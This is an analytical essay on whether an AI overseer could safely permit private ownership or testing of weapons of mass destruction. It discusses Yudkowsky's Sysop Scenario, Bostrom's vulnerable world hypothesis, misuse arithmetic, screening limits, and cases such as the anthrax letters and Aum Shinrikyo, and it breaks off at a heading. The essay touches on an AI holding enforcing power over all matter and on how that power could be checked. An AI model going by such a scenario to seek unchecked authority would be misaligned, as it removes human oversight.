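# Whether an AI could safely let people own or test weapons of mass destruction, and how its limits would be verified

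## The weapons, the kinds of access and the AI overseer

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and most rules about them are meant to stop people from having them. Governments enforce these rules with treaties, licences, inspectors, guards and threats because they cannot watch every owner all the time. An advanced AI system might be able to. If it could, it might let people own such weapons, or even set them off, and step in only when somebody was about to get hurt. For this to be safe, the AI would have to prevent misuse reliably, and everybody else would need a way to check that it does, because people living near the weapons would have little reason to rely on the AI's word alone.

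A person might ask an AI overseer for permission to keep a nuclear device and eventually set it off in a remote, uninhabited place. She has no quarrel with anyone. She may be a collector, or she may think that what she does with her own property in an empty desert is her own business. No government today would agree, and refusing does little harm because hardly anybody wants such a thing. But if she is honest and nothing goes wrong, a flat refusal takes something from her without protecting anyone. The difficulty is in knowing whether both conditions hold.

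### Weapons of mass destruction and ultraweapons

The standard definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) dates from August 1948, when the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons were outside its remit. The commission listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon with destructive effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed.

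Weapons of mass destruction vary widely in how many people they would kill. A single chemical shell is a WMD, and so is a device that scatters radioactive material over a few streets, but neither would destroy a city. The size of the worst outcome matters more than the category when deciding what an overseer could permit. An "ultraweapon" is any weapon, existing or not yet invented, that could kill a city's population or more in a single use. A hydrogen bomb is both a WMD and an ultraweapon.

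No treaty defines "ultraweapon", and similar terms come from fiction and from writing about future technology. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *super weapon* cites E. E. Smith's story "Robot Nemesis", from June 1939. It also cites Kurt Vonnegut's 1950 story "Report on the Barnhouse Effect", in which a professor acts as a sort of overseer by using the power of his mind to wreck the world's armaments. Writers on AI safety now use "superweapons" for things that may become possible. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives the examples of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life) and swarms of autonomous drones. Mirror life would fall under the biological heading of the 1948 list, while a drone swarm would count only under the clause on comparable effects. The essay also argues that AI could make such weapons cheap enough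 for groups other than states. If that is right, a private applicant is more plausible than she may seem.

### Six kinds of access, four kinds of misuse

"Having" a weapon can mean six different things.

| Kind of access | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the weapon | A physics student understands in general terms why a chain reaction releases energy |
| Ability to make it | A country runs a large civil nuclear industry and has never built a bomb |
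| Possession | A depot holds warheads that its guards have no means of setting off |
| Control over firing | A head of government can order a launch without ever having been near a warhead |
| Permission to test | The United States exploded the first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 |
| Use against others | Three weeks later it dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima |

The applicant's request shows why the kinds of access should be kept distinct, though people often confuse them. She wants to possess the device and have permission to test it. She doesn't ask to use it against anyone, and she doesn't need to know how it works or be able to build another. She may not even need control over firing, because she could keep the device for years while somebody else held the means of setting it off.

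A constraint is whatever prevents any of the kinds of access in the table. An overseer that withheld knowledge would interfere early and with many harmless people, including students. One that prevented only use against others would leave people as free as possible, but it would have to stop every attempt at the last moment.

Misuse means harm to others through a weapon that the overseer has permitted, and it can happen in four ways. The applicant may intend it, either because she lied or because she changed over the years. A thief may take the device. Somebody may coerce her, for example by kidnapping her son. Or there may be an accident, such as a fault, a fire or a wrong wind forecast on the day of the test. Accidents happen even to owners with far more resources than she has. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out of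 it, though neither produced a nuclear explosion. By checking the applicant's character, the overseer would learn something about her intentions on that day, but almost nothing about the risk of theft, coercion or accident.

Preventing, detecting and deterring are also easy to confuse. A bank's vault prevents theft, its camera detects it and the threat of prison deters it. Most law works by deterrence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that the state fines a man who won't pay his taxes, jails him if he ignores the fine, and shoots him if he tries to escape. Each step comes after the man has disobeyed, which is tolerable for taxes because the state can collect the money late. Punishment can't restore a destroyed city, and a person who expects to die in the explosion has little to fear from a court.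 Detection does better if the alarm comes early enough for somebody to act. Only prevention counts as a constraint. If an overseer could merely promise to find the culprit, the applicant's neighbours would have no reason to agree to her request.

### The overseer and the Sysop Scenario

An overseer is an AI system with the authority and the means to stop people from using a weapon. A system that only advises or reports is not an overseer, so a program that scans satellite photographs and alerts human inspectors doesn't qualify. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents doesn't qualify either, because the user can look for the information elsewhere.

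*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains an early picture of an overseer in the full sense, the "Sysop Scenario", sketched in a few pages near the end. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the document. "Friendly" means, roughly, that the AI acts in ways people would recognise as benevolent, and "sysop" is computer slang for a system operator. In the glossary, Yudkowsky defines the Sysop as a superintelligent AI that provides an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

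He imagined it coming about in four steps. First, a Friendly AI much more intelligent than humans develops nanotechnology as quickly as it can. Next, it builds the Sysop or becomes it. The Sysop then spreads microscopic machines, or whatever the most advanced possible technology turns out to be, across the Earth. Finally, it offers everyone a choice between staying on Earth and moving into a computer as an "upload", with a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

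The comparison with an operating system is meant fairly literally. When a program needs to write to the disk, it sends a request to the operating system, which either carries it out or returns an error. In the Sysop Scenario people own their matter and do as they like with it, but their commands pass through the Sysop in the same way, and it carries them out unless a command breaks the rules of citizenship. Yudkowsky's examples of forbidden requests are killing someone, taking more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, and uploading or upgrading a person against their will. Somebody who hated interference might never notice the Sysop until, in an example from a footnote, he tried to turn what he owned into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky added that this description was "incredibly anthropomorphic" and sounded like a child's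 fantasy. He meant only to show that an all-powerful system need not meddle.

The Sysop relies purely on prevention, making the attempt fail without punishing it. Of the six kinds of access, it needs to block only the last, use against others, and the other five could in principle stay open.

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss private ownership of nuclear weapons, but his rules suggest an answer to the applicant. Her device uses her own matter, and exploding it in an empty place kills nobody, so long as the Sysop also deals with the fallout. She would seem to be allowed both to own it and to test it. However, the laser example doesn't make clear whether the error responds to building the laser, aiming it or firing it. If the system reacts instantly, the difference hardly matters for a laser, but for a bomb it determines whether she may have one at all.

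The scenario also assumes away most of the practical difficulties. Since the Sysop underlies all matter, nobody can hide a device from it or smuggle one past it, whereas an overseer that worked through cameras, locks and robots would have to find a device before it could control it. In his pages on the scenario, Yudkowsky describes no way for the inhabitants to check the Sysop's conduct. They have to rely on its being Friendly, so the scenario leaves open how the AI's limits would be verified.

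In March 2001, Yudkowsky told one of the mailing lists where he tried out the idea that people would own and control their own "computronium" (matter arranged for computing) through the Sysop, and that an attempt to violate someone's rights would produce an error. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that this bothered him most, because his own machines would make his computronium and then the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with it. His complaint applies to more than the laser, since a person who needs the Sysop's consent for every action, even if it always consents, depends on it in a way that an ordinary owner does not. Yudkowsky's answer, in effect, was that a person who never attacks anyone would never feel the difference. That is some comfort if the rules stay as narrow as he described them, but much less if they become broader.

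Yudkowsky argued for having a Sysop whether attack or defence turns out to be stronger. He observed that no shield of the day could withstand a direct hit by a nuclear weapon, and said that at the limits of technology the contest could go either way. If attack is stronger, one aggressor is enough to start a war, and he expected one to turn up sooner or later among many independent powers. If defence is stronger, the danger is inside the polises, communities of uploaded people that he borrowed from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. A ruling class inside a perfectly defended polis could create and torture as many victims as it liked, and nobody outside could stop it. A single system underneath everything would prevent both. The second half of the argument doesn't depend on weapons of mass destruction, so someone who cares only about the applicant's bomb can leave it aside and would need only a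 much less intrusive overseer.

After setting out the case for a Sysop, Yudkowsky wrote, "But that is simply my personal opinion." He added that the programmers of a Friendly AI would not get to decide whether there should be a Sysop, because that would depend on what the AI predicted a Sysop would lead to. If somebody showed that neither problem existed, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He also treated the usual objections as factual claims that, if true, would force a world of many independent civilisations. These included the objections that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket. This treatment suits the eggs-in-one-basket objection, but another on his list, that imposing any one underlying moral rule is morally unacceptable, looks like a moral claim that no prediction could settle.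 In a mailing-list reply from around the same time, *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, he called the scenario a prediction and not a decision, and said it was useful because it let people say that they knew of no unsolvable problem on the way to superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky's later position

In 2001 Yudkowsky called giving up AI development "implausible to the point of impossibility", and suggested that anyone who believed in a planetwide halt should first try one on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He thought the sensible course was to build a Friendly AI before anyone built another kind. He soon lost confidence in his own early work. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how he looked back, in late 2002, at the AI proposals he had made in 1997.

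Yudkowsky now wants AI development halted. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, he told the *New York Times* that all the leading AI developers should be shut down, and that the law should treat the better and worse ones alike. He wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten summarised its proposal as an immediate ban on all AI capabilities research, to be lifted only in some distant future when the prospects look better. Yudkowsky wants this because he expects people to fail at giving an advanced AI goals that would keep it from killing everyone. A reviewer for Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on several open questions.

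So he has changed his mind about whether anybody can build a friendly overseer, which leaves the older question of what a friendly one could safely permit about where it was. But the ban he favours would rule out the overseer too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would forbid any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). It would also require anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to keep them in declared sites under international monitoring. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because this definition depends on capability, an AI able to stop anyone, anywhere,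 from firing a weapon would very probably meet it, even if its intentions were kind.

As of October 2026, no AI system controls matter at large or has legal authority over anyone's weapons. The nearest thing to such an overseer in use is the refusal of some models to help with dangerous requests. Yudkowsky, who is as alarmed as anyone, was arguing in April 2026 for laws to prevent the catastrophe, which only makes sense if the system he fears does not exist yet.

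## Many owners and the limits of screening people

The applicant who wants to explode a nuclear device in an empty desert may never hurt anybody, if she is as honest as she seems. But an overseer that approved her request would have no good reason to refuse the next person with an equally clean record, or the ten-thousandth. The best-known argument against letting people own ultraweapons is that, with so many owners, free ownership would end in catastrophe even though almost all of them would be harmless.

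An early version of it lies behind the expectation of Yudkowsky that an aggressor would eventually appear among many independent powers. He compared the arrival of one advanced AI after another to flipping through a deck of cards, where "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades". In his version the cards are AIs, but the reasoning works equally well for people who own bombs. It needs four premises:

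1. Many independent parties each have the means to cause a catastrophe.
2. In any given year, each party has some chance of causing one, however small.
3. That chance doesn't shrink towards zero as the years pass.
4. Nobody can stop the catastrophe once it has begun.

If all four are true, the risk adds up year after year and a catastrophe is eventually close to certain.

### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

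In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to weapons in the hands of ordinary people. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

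In Bostrom's telling, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and explaining spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students speculate about why, and some guess correctly. If it bans glass, broken pieces still lie all over the landscape. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen blow up cities. The survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

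Nobody can make a bomb this way, but some future invention might be as easy to use and as destructive. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

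Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. A single hydrogen bomb wouldn't come close, but Bostrom still counts a hydrogen bomb that was easy to make as a vulnerability of civilisation, because hundreds of people would probably each destroy at least one city. Likewise, the applicant's device alone could never meet his threshold, but a rule that let everybody have one might.

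Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The arithmetic of many owners

Let N be the number of owners and p each owner's chance of misusing the weapon in a given year. Each owner then has a 1 − p chance of getting through the year without misusing it. If the owners act independently, the chance that none of them misuses it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

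If each of 10,000 owners has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing a weapon in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year is about 63%. On average there would be one misuse per year, with two or three in some years and none in others. The chance of ten years without any is about 1 in 22,000.

Suppose people would tolerate a 1% chance of misuse per century. The right-hand column below gives the risk that each owner could pose.

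| Owners | Chance of at least one misuse in a year, at 1 in 10,000 per owner | Yearly chance per owner that keeps the total near 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 1 in 10 billion |

One in 100 million is a very demanding standard. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 intentional homicides in 2021, or roughly one for every 17,000 people alive. If each killer had one victim, the owners would need to be almost six thousand times less likely to misuse their weapons than an average person is to commit a murder. And p also has to cover theft, coercion and accidents. In 2017 the public health researchers David Hemenway, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller estimated that thieves take about 380,000 guns a year from American owners, roughly one in every thousand in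 private hands. People would presumably guard a nuclear device better than a handgun, but thefts would have to be about a hundred thousand times rarer to meet the standard.

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can end it. The median survival time is about 0.7 divided by the number of such people times each person's yearly chance of ending it. To guess how many people could do so with some future genetic technique, he searched a database of medical papers and found about 180,000 authors with five or more publications on genetic techniques over eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median of 3.8 years if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year. This assumes that every experienced geneticist could bring down civilisation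 without help, and nobody has shown that even one could. For nuclear weapons, Sotos put the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

Some owners are also riskier than others. In another example from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the median is 251 years if 2,755 parties each have a one-in-a-million annual chance, but 4.2 years if one of them has a 15% chance instead. This is encouraging for screening, because if a few people carry most of the risk, excluding them would remove most of it.

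The formula assumes that owners' decisions are independent, so it may overstate or understate the risk. Bostrom expects one nuclear attack to put the idea into other people's heads, which would make later years worse than the formula predicts. If all 10,000 owners instead belonged to one disciplined organisation, they would behave like a single owner. Misuse in any given year would then be much less likely than 63%, but it could involve 10,000 weapons.

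The 1% standard is a choice, and the applicant might object that no government has had to meet it. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. One scholar whom Bostrom cites put the chance of nuclear war between the superpowers during the Cold War above one half, while others, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, have held that the risk was always very low. If Kennedy was even roughly right, the nuclear states have fallen far short of the standard. That seems to me more a reason to worry about the nine states that already have nuclear weapons than to add 10,000 owners.

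### Doubts about the premises

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no threat would deter them, but he gives no data. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, but few known criminals or terrorists have clearly wanted to destroy a whole city. Bostrom points to hackers who paralyse city services for money, politics or curiosity, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

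How much this matters depends on the number of owners. Suppose the true figure is a thousand times smaller than Bostrom's, so that only about eight such people exist. If everybody on Earth could have a bomb, those eight could still destroy eight cities. But if the overseer picked 10,000 owners at random, the chance that any of the eight was among them would be 1 in 100,000. With Bostrom's figure, it would be 1%. With a modest number of owners, then, most of the danger would come from ordinary quarrels, theft, coercion and accidents, and from the fact that people who want a nuclear weapon are not a random sample of humanity.

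In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about what the people in the residual are like. He compares them to the richest 1%, a group whose membership changes every year, and thinks that totalitarianism creates many of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father, a physicist, to death. A novel is weak evidence about real causes. But if he is right that people join and leave the group, politics could shrink it, and an overseer that checks each owner only once could miss people who join later.

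The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ordinary people are gaining the means to do mass harm. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more harm, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

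Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. One reason for caution is that experts have misjudged dangerous technologies before. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

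Hanson's objection to the claim that the world is becoming easier to destroy is a good one, but it supports the applicant's case much less. If an overseer allowed 10,000 people to keep nuclear devices, those people would have the means of destruction whatever the earlier trend. As a reader pointed out under Hanson's post, thieves don't pay to build the devices, so the cost of building them wouldn't hold anyone back either.

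The premise that nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has begun would be false if defences, such as a shield against the applicant's bomb, became good enough. In Sotos's model, better defences reduce the number of people able to end civilisation. Nielsen adds that the laws of physics alone don't determine how dangerous something is. For example, whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems.

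Attackers have had the advantage so far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s to intercept incoming nuclear missiles, which never produced an impermeable defence despite heavy spending. In biology, an engineered disease could spread faster than anyone could develop a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defences because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

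An overseer that issues permits would have an easier task, because it could permit only weapons against which a working defence exists. As of 2026, though, there is no such defence against a nuclear device in the middle of a city.

### Can a test find the dangerous people?

The remaining hope is to choose owners whose chance of misuse is low enough. Suppose that 10 million people apply and that 10 of them would commit mass murder. The overseer has a test that is right 99% of the time, for dangerous and harmless people alike. On average it flags 9.9 of the 10 dangerous applicants, but it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 100,000 people. Only about one in 10,000 of those it flags is dangerous. The base rate, the share of dangerous people among the applicants, is so low that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

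The overseer only has to refuse a nuclear device to the applicants it flags. Some 100,000 harmless people would then have to live without nuclear weapons, as nearly everybody does now. Locking up everybody it flagged would be monstrous. Bostrom guesses that after the loss of a few great cities the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but here the number would be about ten thousand.

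Dangerous people who pass the test are a bigger problem. There is roughly a 10% chance that at least one of the ten dangerous applicants passes, and all 9.9 million people who pass would own weapons. If the overseer chose only 10,000 of them at random, the average risk per owner would be about 1 in 100 million. That is about the standard in the table, so screening works in theory.

The test works only because the example is generous. If all ten dangerous people were among 10,000 applicants, which is likely if mass murderers want nuclear weapons more than other people do, the same test would leave a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per owner, a thousand times too high.

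Nobody could show that the test catches at least 99% of dangerous people either, because no suitable group exists to try it on. To be 95% confident, the testers would have to catch every one of about 300 known would-be mass murderers who were all doing their best to pass.

Actual tests are much worse. In a 2003 review of lie detectors, the US National Research Council worked through an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, using favourable assumptions about accuracy. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent employees. A more lenient setting would fail only 39 innocent employees, but eight of the spies would pass.

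Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from an easy weapon of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need one, ten or a thousand such people to devastate civilisation. If there are a thousand, cutting the number to 500 helps only if the weapon needs between 500 and 1,000. He is more hopeful about stricter screening in the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories could use it, because the screening could allow time for other measures.

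### What reliability programmes do

For decades, governments have screened people who work with weapons of mass destruction. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Before certifying candidates, officials interview them and check their backgrounds and medical records. Afterwards, supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report anything that might affect a person's reliability, such as heavy drinking or a serious illness, and the commander can suspend that person at once. The Department of Energy runs a similar Human Reliability Program for its nuclear workers, with yearly medical and psychological assessments and random drug tests.

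American laboratories must assess the suitability of staff who will have access to dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies vet the same people. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this system. Other countries may have laxer rules, so a dangerous person could seek access there. The checks also mostly control access to samples, although information is increasingly the greater danger.

In the 1970s and 1980s the Pentagon removed thousands of people a year from its personnel reliability programme, many of them for abusing drugs or alcohol. All of them had passed the initial screening, which suggests that a clean record goes out of date fairly quickly. Their removal doesn't show that any of them would have misused a weapon, and nobody has run a controlled comparison with unscreened staff.

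No one has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority. But locks, guards and rules against being alone with a weapon also constrained the screened staff, so screening can't be the only reason for this record.

Even a perfect record would prove little. Suppose a programme had covered 100,000 people for 50 years, or five million person-years, with no misuse. When something hasn't happened in n trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3 in n. Here that is about 1 in 1.7 million per year, which is 60 times higher than the standard for 10,000 owners. Showing that those owners meet the standard would take 300 million person-years without an incident, or 30,000 years. If an overseer claimed to choose its owners perfectly, the applicant's neighbours could not confirm that from its record in any useful length of time either.

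### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The investigation was the largest into a biological weapons attack in American history, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, had sent the letters and acted alone.

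The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains how investigators reached this conclusion after spending more than 600,000 hours on the case and looking at over 1,000 possible suspects. For years they suspected Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the institute. He had once had access to the right strain of anthrax and had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used to treat it, though he also had an infection that the drug could treat. In 2007 genetic testing traced the spores to a single flask that Ivins had created and maintained, in rooms Hatfill had never had access to. Even the FBI, with seven years to look for an attacker it knew existed, spent years suspecting an innocent man while Ivins, whom it later named as the attacker, kept working at the institute.

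Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from. The case against him therefore also depends on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government had cleared to handle one of its most dangerous pathogens. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history had been available to the Army and should have kept him from getting a security clearance. Better screening might have stopped him. However, he passed a lie detector test early in the investigation, and examiners decided only later that he had probably used tricks to beat it.

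### Aum Shinrikyo

According to the FBI, Ivins was a lone insider. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had many members and money, and its leaders wanted mass death. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Bostrom writes that the group had also sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

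Aum would have been a difficult case for any screening programme. Japan recognised it as a religious organisation in 1989, and it attracted graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine. One of the men who released the sarin, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon. If he had applied to an overseer a few years earlier, he might have looked like an ideal owner. A group like this can put forward its most respectable member, who doesn't have to want the end of the world when he applies, as long as he obeys the group later.

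Aum is also the best evidence that intent and money aren't enough to kill on a large scale. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders had hoped. The difficulty of making and using the weapons limited the deaths, and an overseer that let people own finished devices would remove much of that difficulty.

### Constraints on the weapon

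Screening lowers the risk, but nothing in the record suggests that it could reduce the risk from each of 10,000 owners to 1 in 100 million, and nobody could verify it if it did. The standard is easier to meet with very few owners, but even a single owner's yearly risk from theft, coercion, accident and bad intentions combined would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

A safeguard built into the weapon can reduce the risk that remains after screening. Suppose that a screened owner has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of attempting to use the weapon, and that the safeguard fails to stop 1 attempt in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, the combined risk is 1 in 100 million per owner per year. Unlike screening, the safeguard also protects against a thief or a kidnapper.

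A lock is also easier to test than a screening process. Engineers can attack it repeatedly, and 3,000 failed attempts in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that it gives way less than one time in 1,000, at least against the kinds of attack they tried. An attacker may think of another kind, and the cleverness that got him past the screening may help him do so. In that case, failures of the screening and the lock are related, and multiplying their probabilities understates the risk.

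When there are more than a few owners, constraints have to act on the weapon as well as on the person. This is possible for a nuclear device, which is a single object that somebody can lock, guard or keep in pieces. It is much harder for a contagious microbe, because a lock on the container can't stop the microbe from multiplying once some of it has escaped. The overseer would have to prevent anyone from possessing a weapon of that kind.

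## Owning a weapon without the power to use it

Suppose the overseer lets the applicant keep a nuclear device on her ranch but locks it so that nobody, including her, can set it off without the overseer's consent. One could reasonably ask in what sense the device is hers, and whether the usual reasons for letting people own weapons apply to one that its owner can't fire.

### Which parts of ownership survive

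Lawyers often start from Tony Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership", which lists eleven "incidents" of ownership, the rights and burdens that an owner has in a mature legal system. Honoré was Oxford's Regius Professor of Civil Law from 1971 to 1988, according to the *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (2012).

| Incident | Ordinary meaning | For a nuclear device that its owner can't fire |
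|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Keep the thing and keep others away from it | Survives, though the overseer must be able to inspect it |
| Right to use | Use it as one likes | She can look at it but not fire it |
| Right to manage | Decide who else may use it, and how | She can admit visitors but can't let them fire it |
| Right to the income | Keep what it earns | Survives, so she can sell tickets |
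| Right to the capital | Sell it, give it away, use it up or destroy it | She can sell only to an approved buyer, and needs consent to explode it |
| Right to security | Nobody may take it away at will | Weak, because the overseer may have to seize it |
| Transmissibility | Leave it to one's heirs | Only heirs who pass the same checks can inherit |
| Absence of term | Ownership doesn't expire on a fixed date | Survives, subject to repeated checks |
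| Prohibition of harmful use | The owner must not harm others with it | Survives, and the lock enforces it |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can take it to cover debts | Has to go, or a bank could acquire a bomb |
| Residuary character | When somebody else's right over it ends, the owner regains the power | Has to go, or she could fire it if the overseer broke down |

The last row is the least obvious. A landlord gets the flat back when the lease runs out, because control returns to the owner when other people's claims end. If the same rule applied to the bomb, the applicant would gain full control just when nobody could stop her.

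Honoré didn't think that an owner needs every incident of ownership. The owner of a listed house in England can't knock it down without permission, but it is still her house. There is disagreement about how many incidents an owner can lose and still count as an owner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "bundle theory", on which property is whatever entitlements the law grants in a given case, and an opposing view that property has a core meaning, especially for land and movable things. The applicant owns an unusual bundle of entitlements on the first view, but on the second she might be closer to the caretaker of somebody else's bomb.

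*'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'* adds that the bundle contains privileges, powers and immunities as well as rights in the strict sense. The owner has lost the privilege of firing the weapon and much of her immunity, since the overseer can change her position without asking her. Worley's complaint about the Sysop was largely about this loss of immunity.

### The case for private ownership

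The arguments for private weapons come mostly from the debate about guns. In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, Michael Huemer (2003) starts from a presumption of liberty, under which people may do as they like unless there is a positive reason against it, such as harm or excessive risk to others. He argues that owning a gun harms nobody, because although it makes a crime easier, the crime still takes a separate decision. He concludes that there is a prima facie right to own a gun, which strong enough reasons can override.

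Huemer thinks the right to own a gun matters for recreation, because shooting is a way of life for many owners, and for self-defence. He imagines a killer breaking into a house while an accomplice takes the gun from the victim's bedside. He thinks the accomplice has done something close to murder, and that a general gun ban is a similar kind of wrong. On his view, a ban would be justified only if the harms of private guns were many times greater than the benefits.

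The applicant can use the first half of this. She wants the device for her own satisfaction, and Huemer is right that people who don't share a hobby tend to see no value in it. But his own test of excessive risk counts heavily against an unlocked bomb. He puts accidental gun deaths in the United States at about 0.3 per 100,000 people a year and the number of gun owners at 77 million, which comes to roughly one death a year for every 90,000 owners. If accidental nuclear explosions were as common per owner as accidental gun deaths, and each killed 100,000 people, the average owner would kill slightly more than one person a year.

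Self-defence is a weaker argument for owning such weapons. A writer defending gun ownership in Public Discourse (2018) argues that defence must be proportionate to the threat, so the case for guns doesn't extend to nuclear weapons. Others doubt that the two are so easy to separate. Mises Wire recounts an argument by the philosopher Christopher Freiman, in which a man called Bobby builds an atomic bomb from materials he legitimately owns. Freiman claims that the usual appeals to self-defence, property and resistance to tyranny would protect the bomb too, and concludes that gun policy should depend on costs and benefits. Proportionality does answer the self-defence part of his argument in most cases, since stopping a burglar doesn't require a nuclear weapon.

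A person might need a nuclear weapon to defend herself against somebody else who has one, but an overseer that locks everybody's devices changes that. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog objects to comparisons like Huemer's, arguing that the proper analogy for a ban is a third party who disarms both attacker and victim and then protects the victim. Few governments reliably provide that protection. An overseer that prevented every nuclear attack would fit the analogy, at least for nuclear attacks.

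That leaves distrust of whoever holds the monopoly. Some libertarians take this distrust a long way. Another article on Mises Wire attacks the economist Bertrand Lemennicier's essay "Nuclear Weapons: Proliferation or Monopoly?" for treating nuclear arms as a guarantor of freedom. The criticism seems fair to me for private bombs, because a weapon that kills indiscriminately is a poor way to resist a government that lives among its citizens. The distrust is reasonable, but a locked device does nothing to address it. An applicant who fears the overseer needs a weapon the overseer can't disable, and she can't have one. Of the arguments for private ownership, only the argument from liberty supports owning a bomb that someone else keeps locked.

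### Risk to the neighbours

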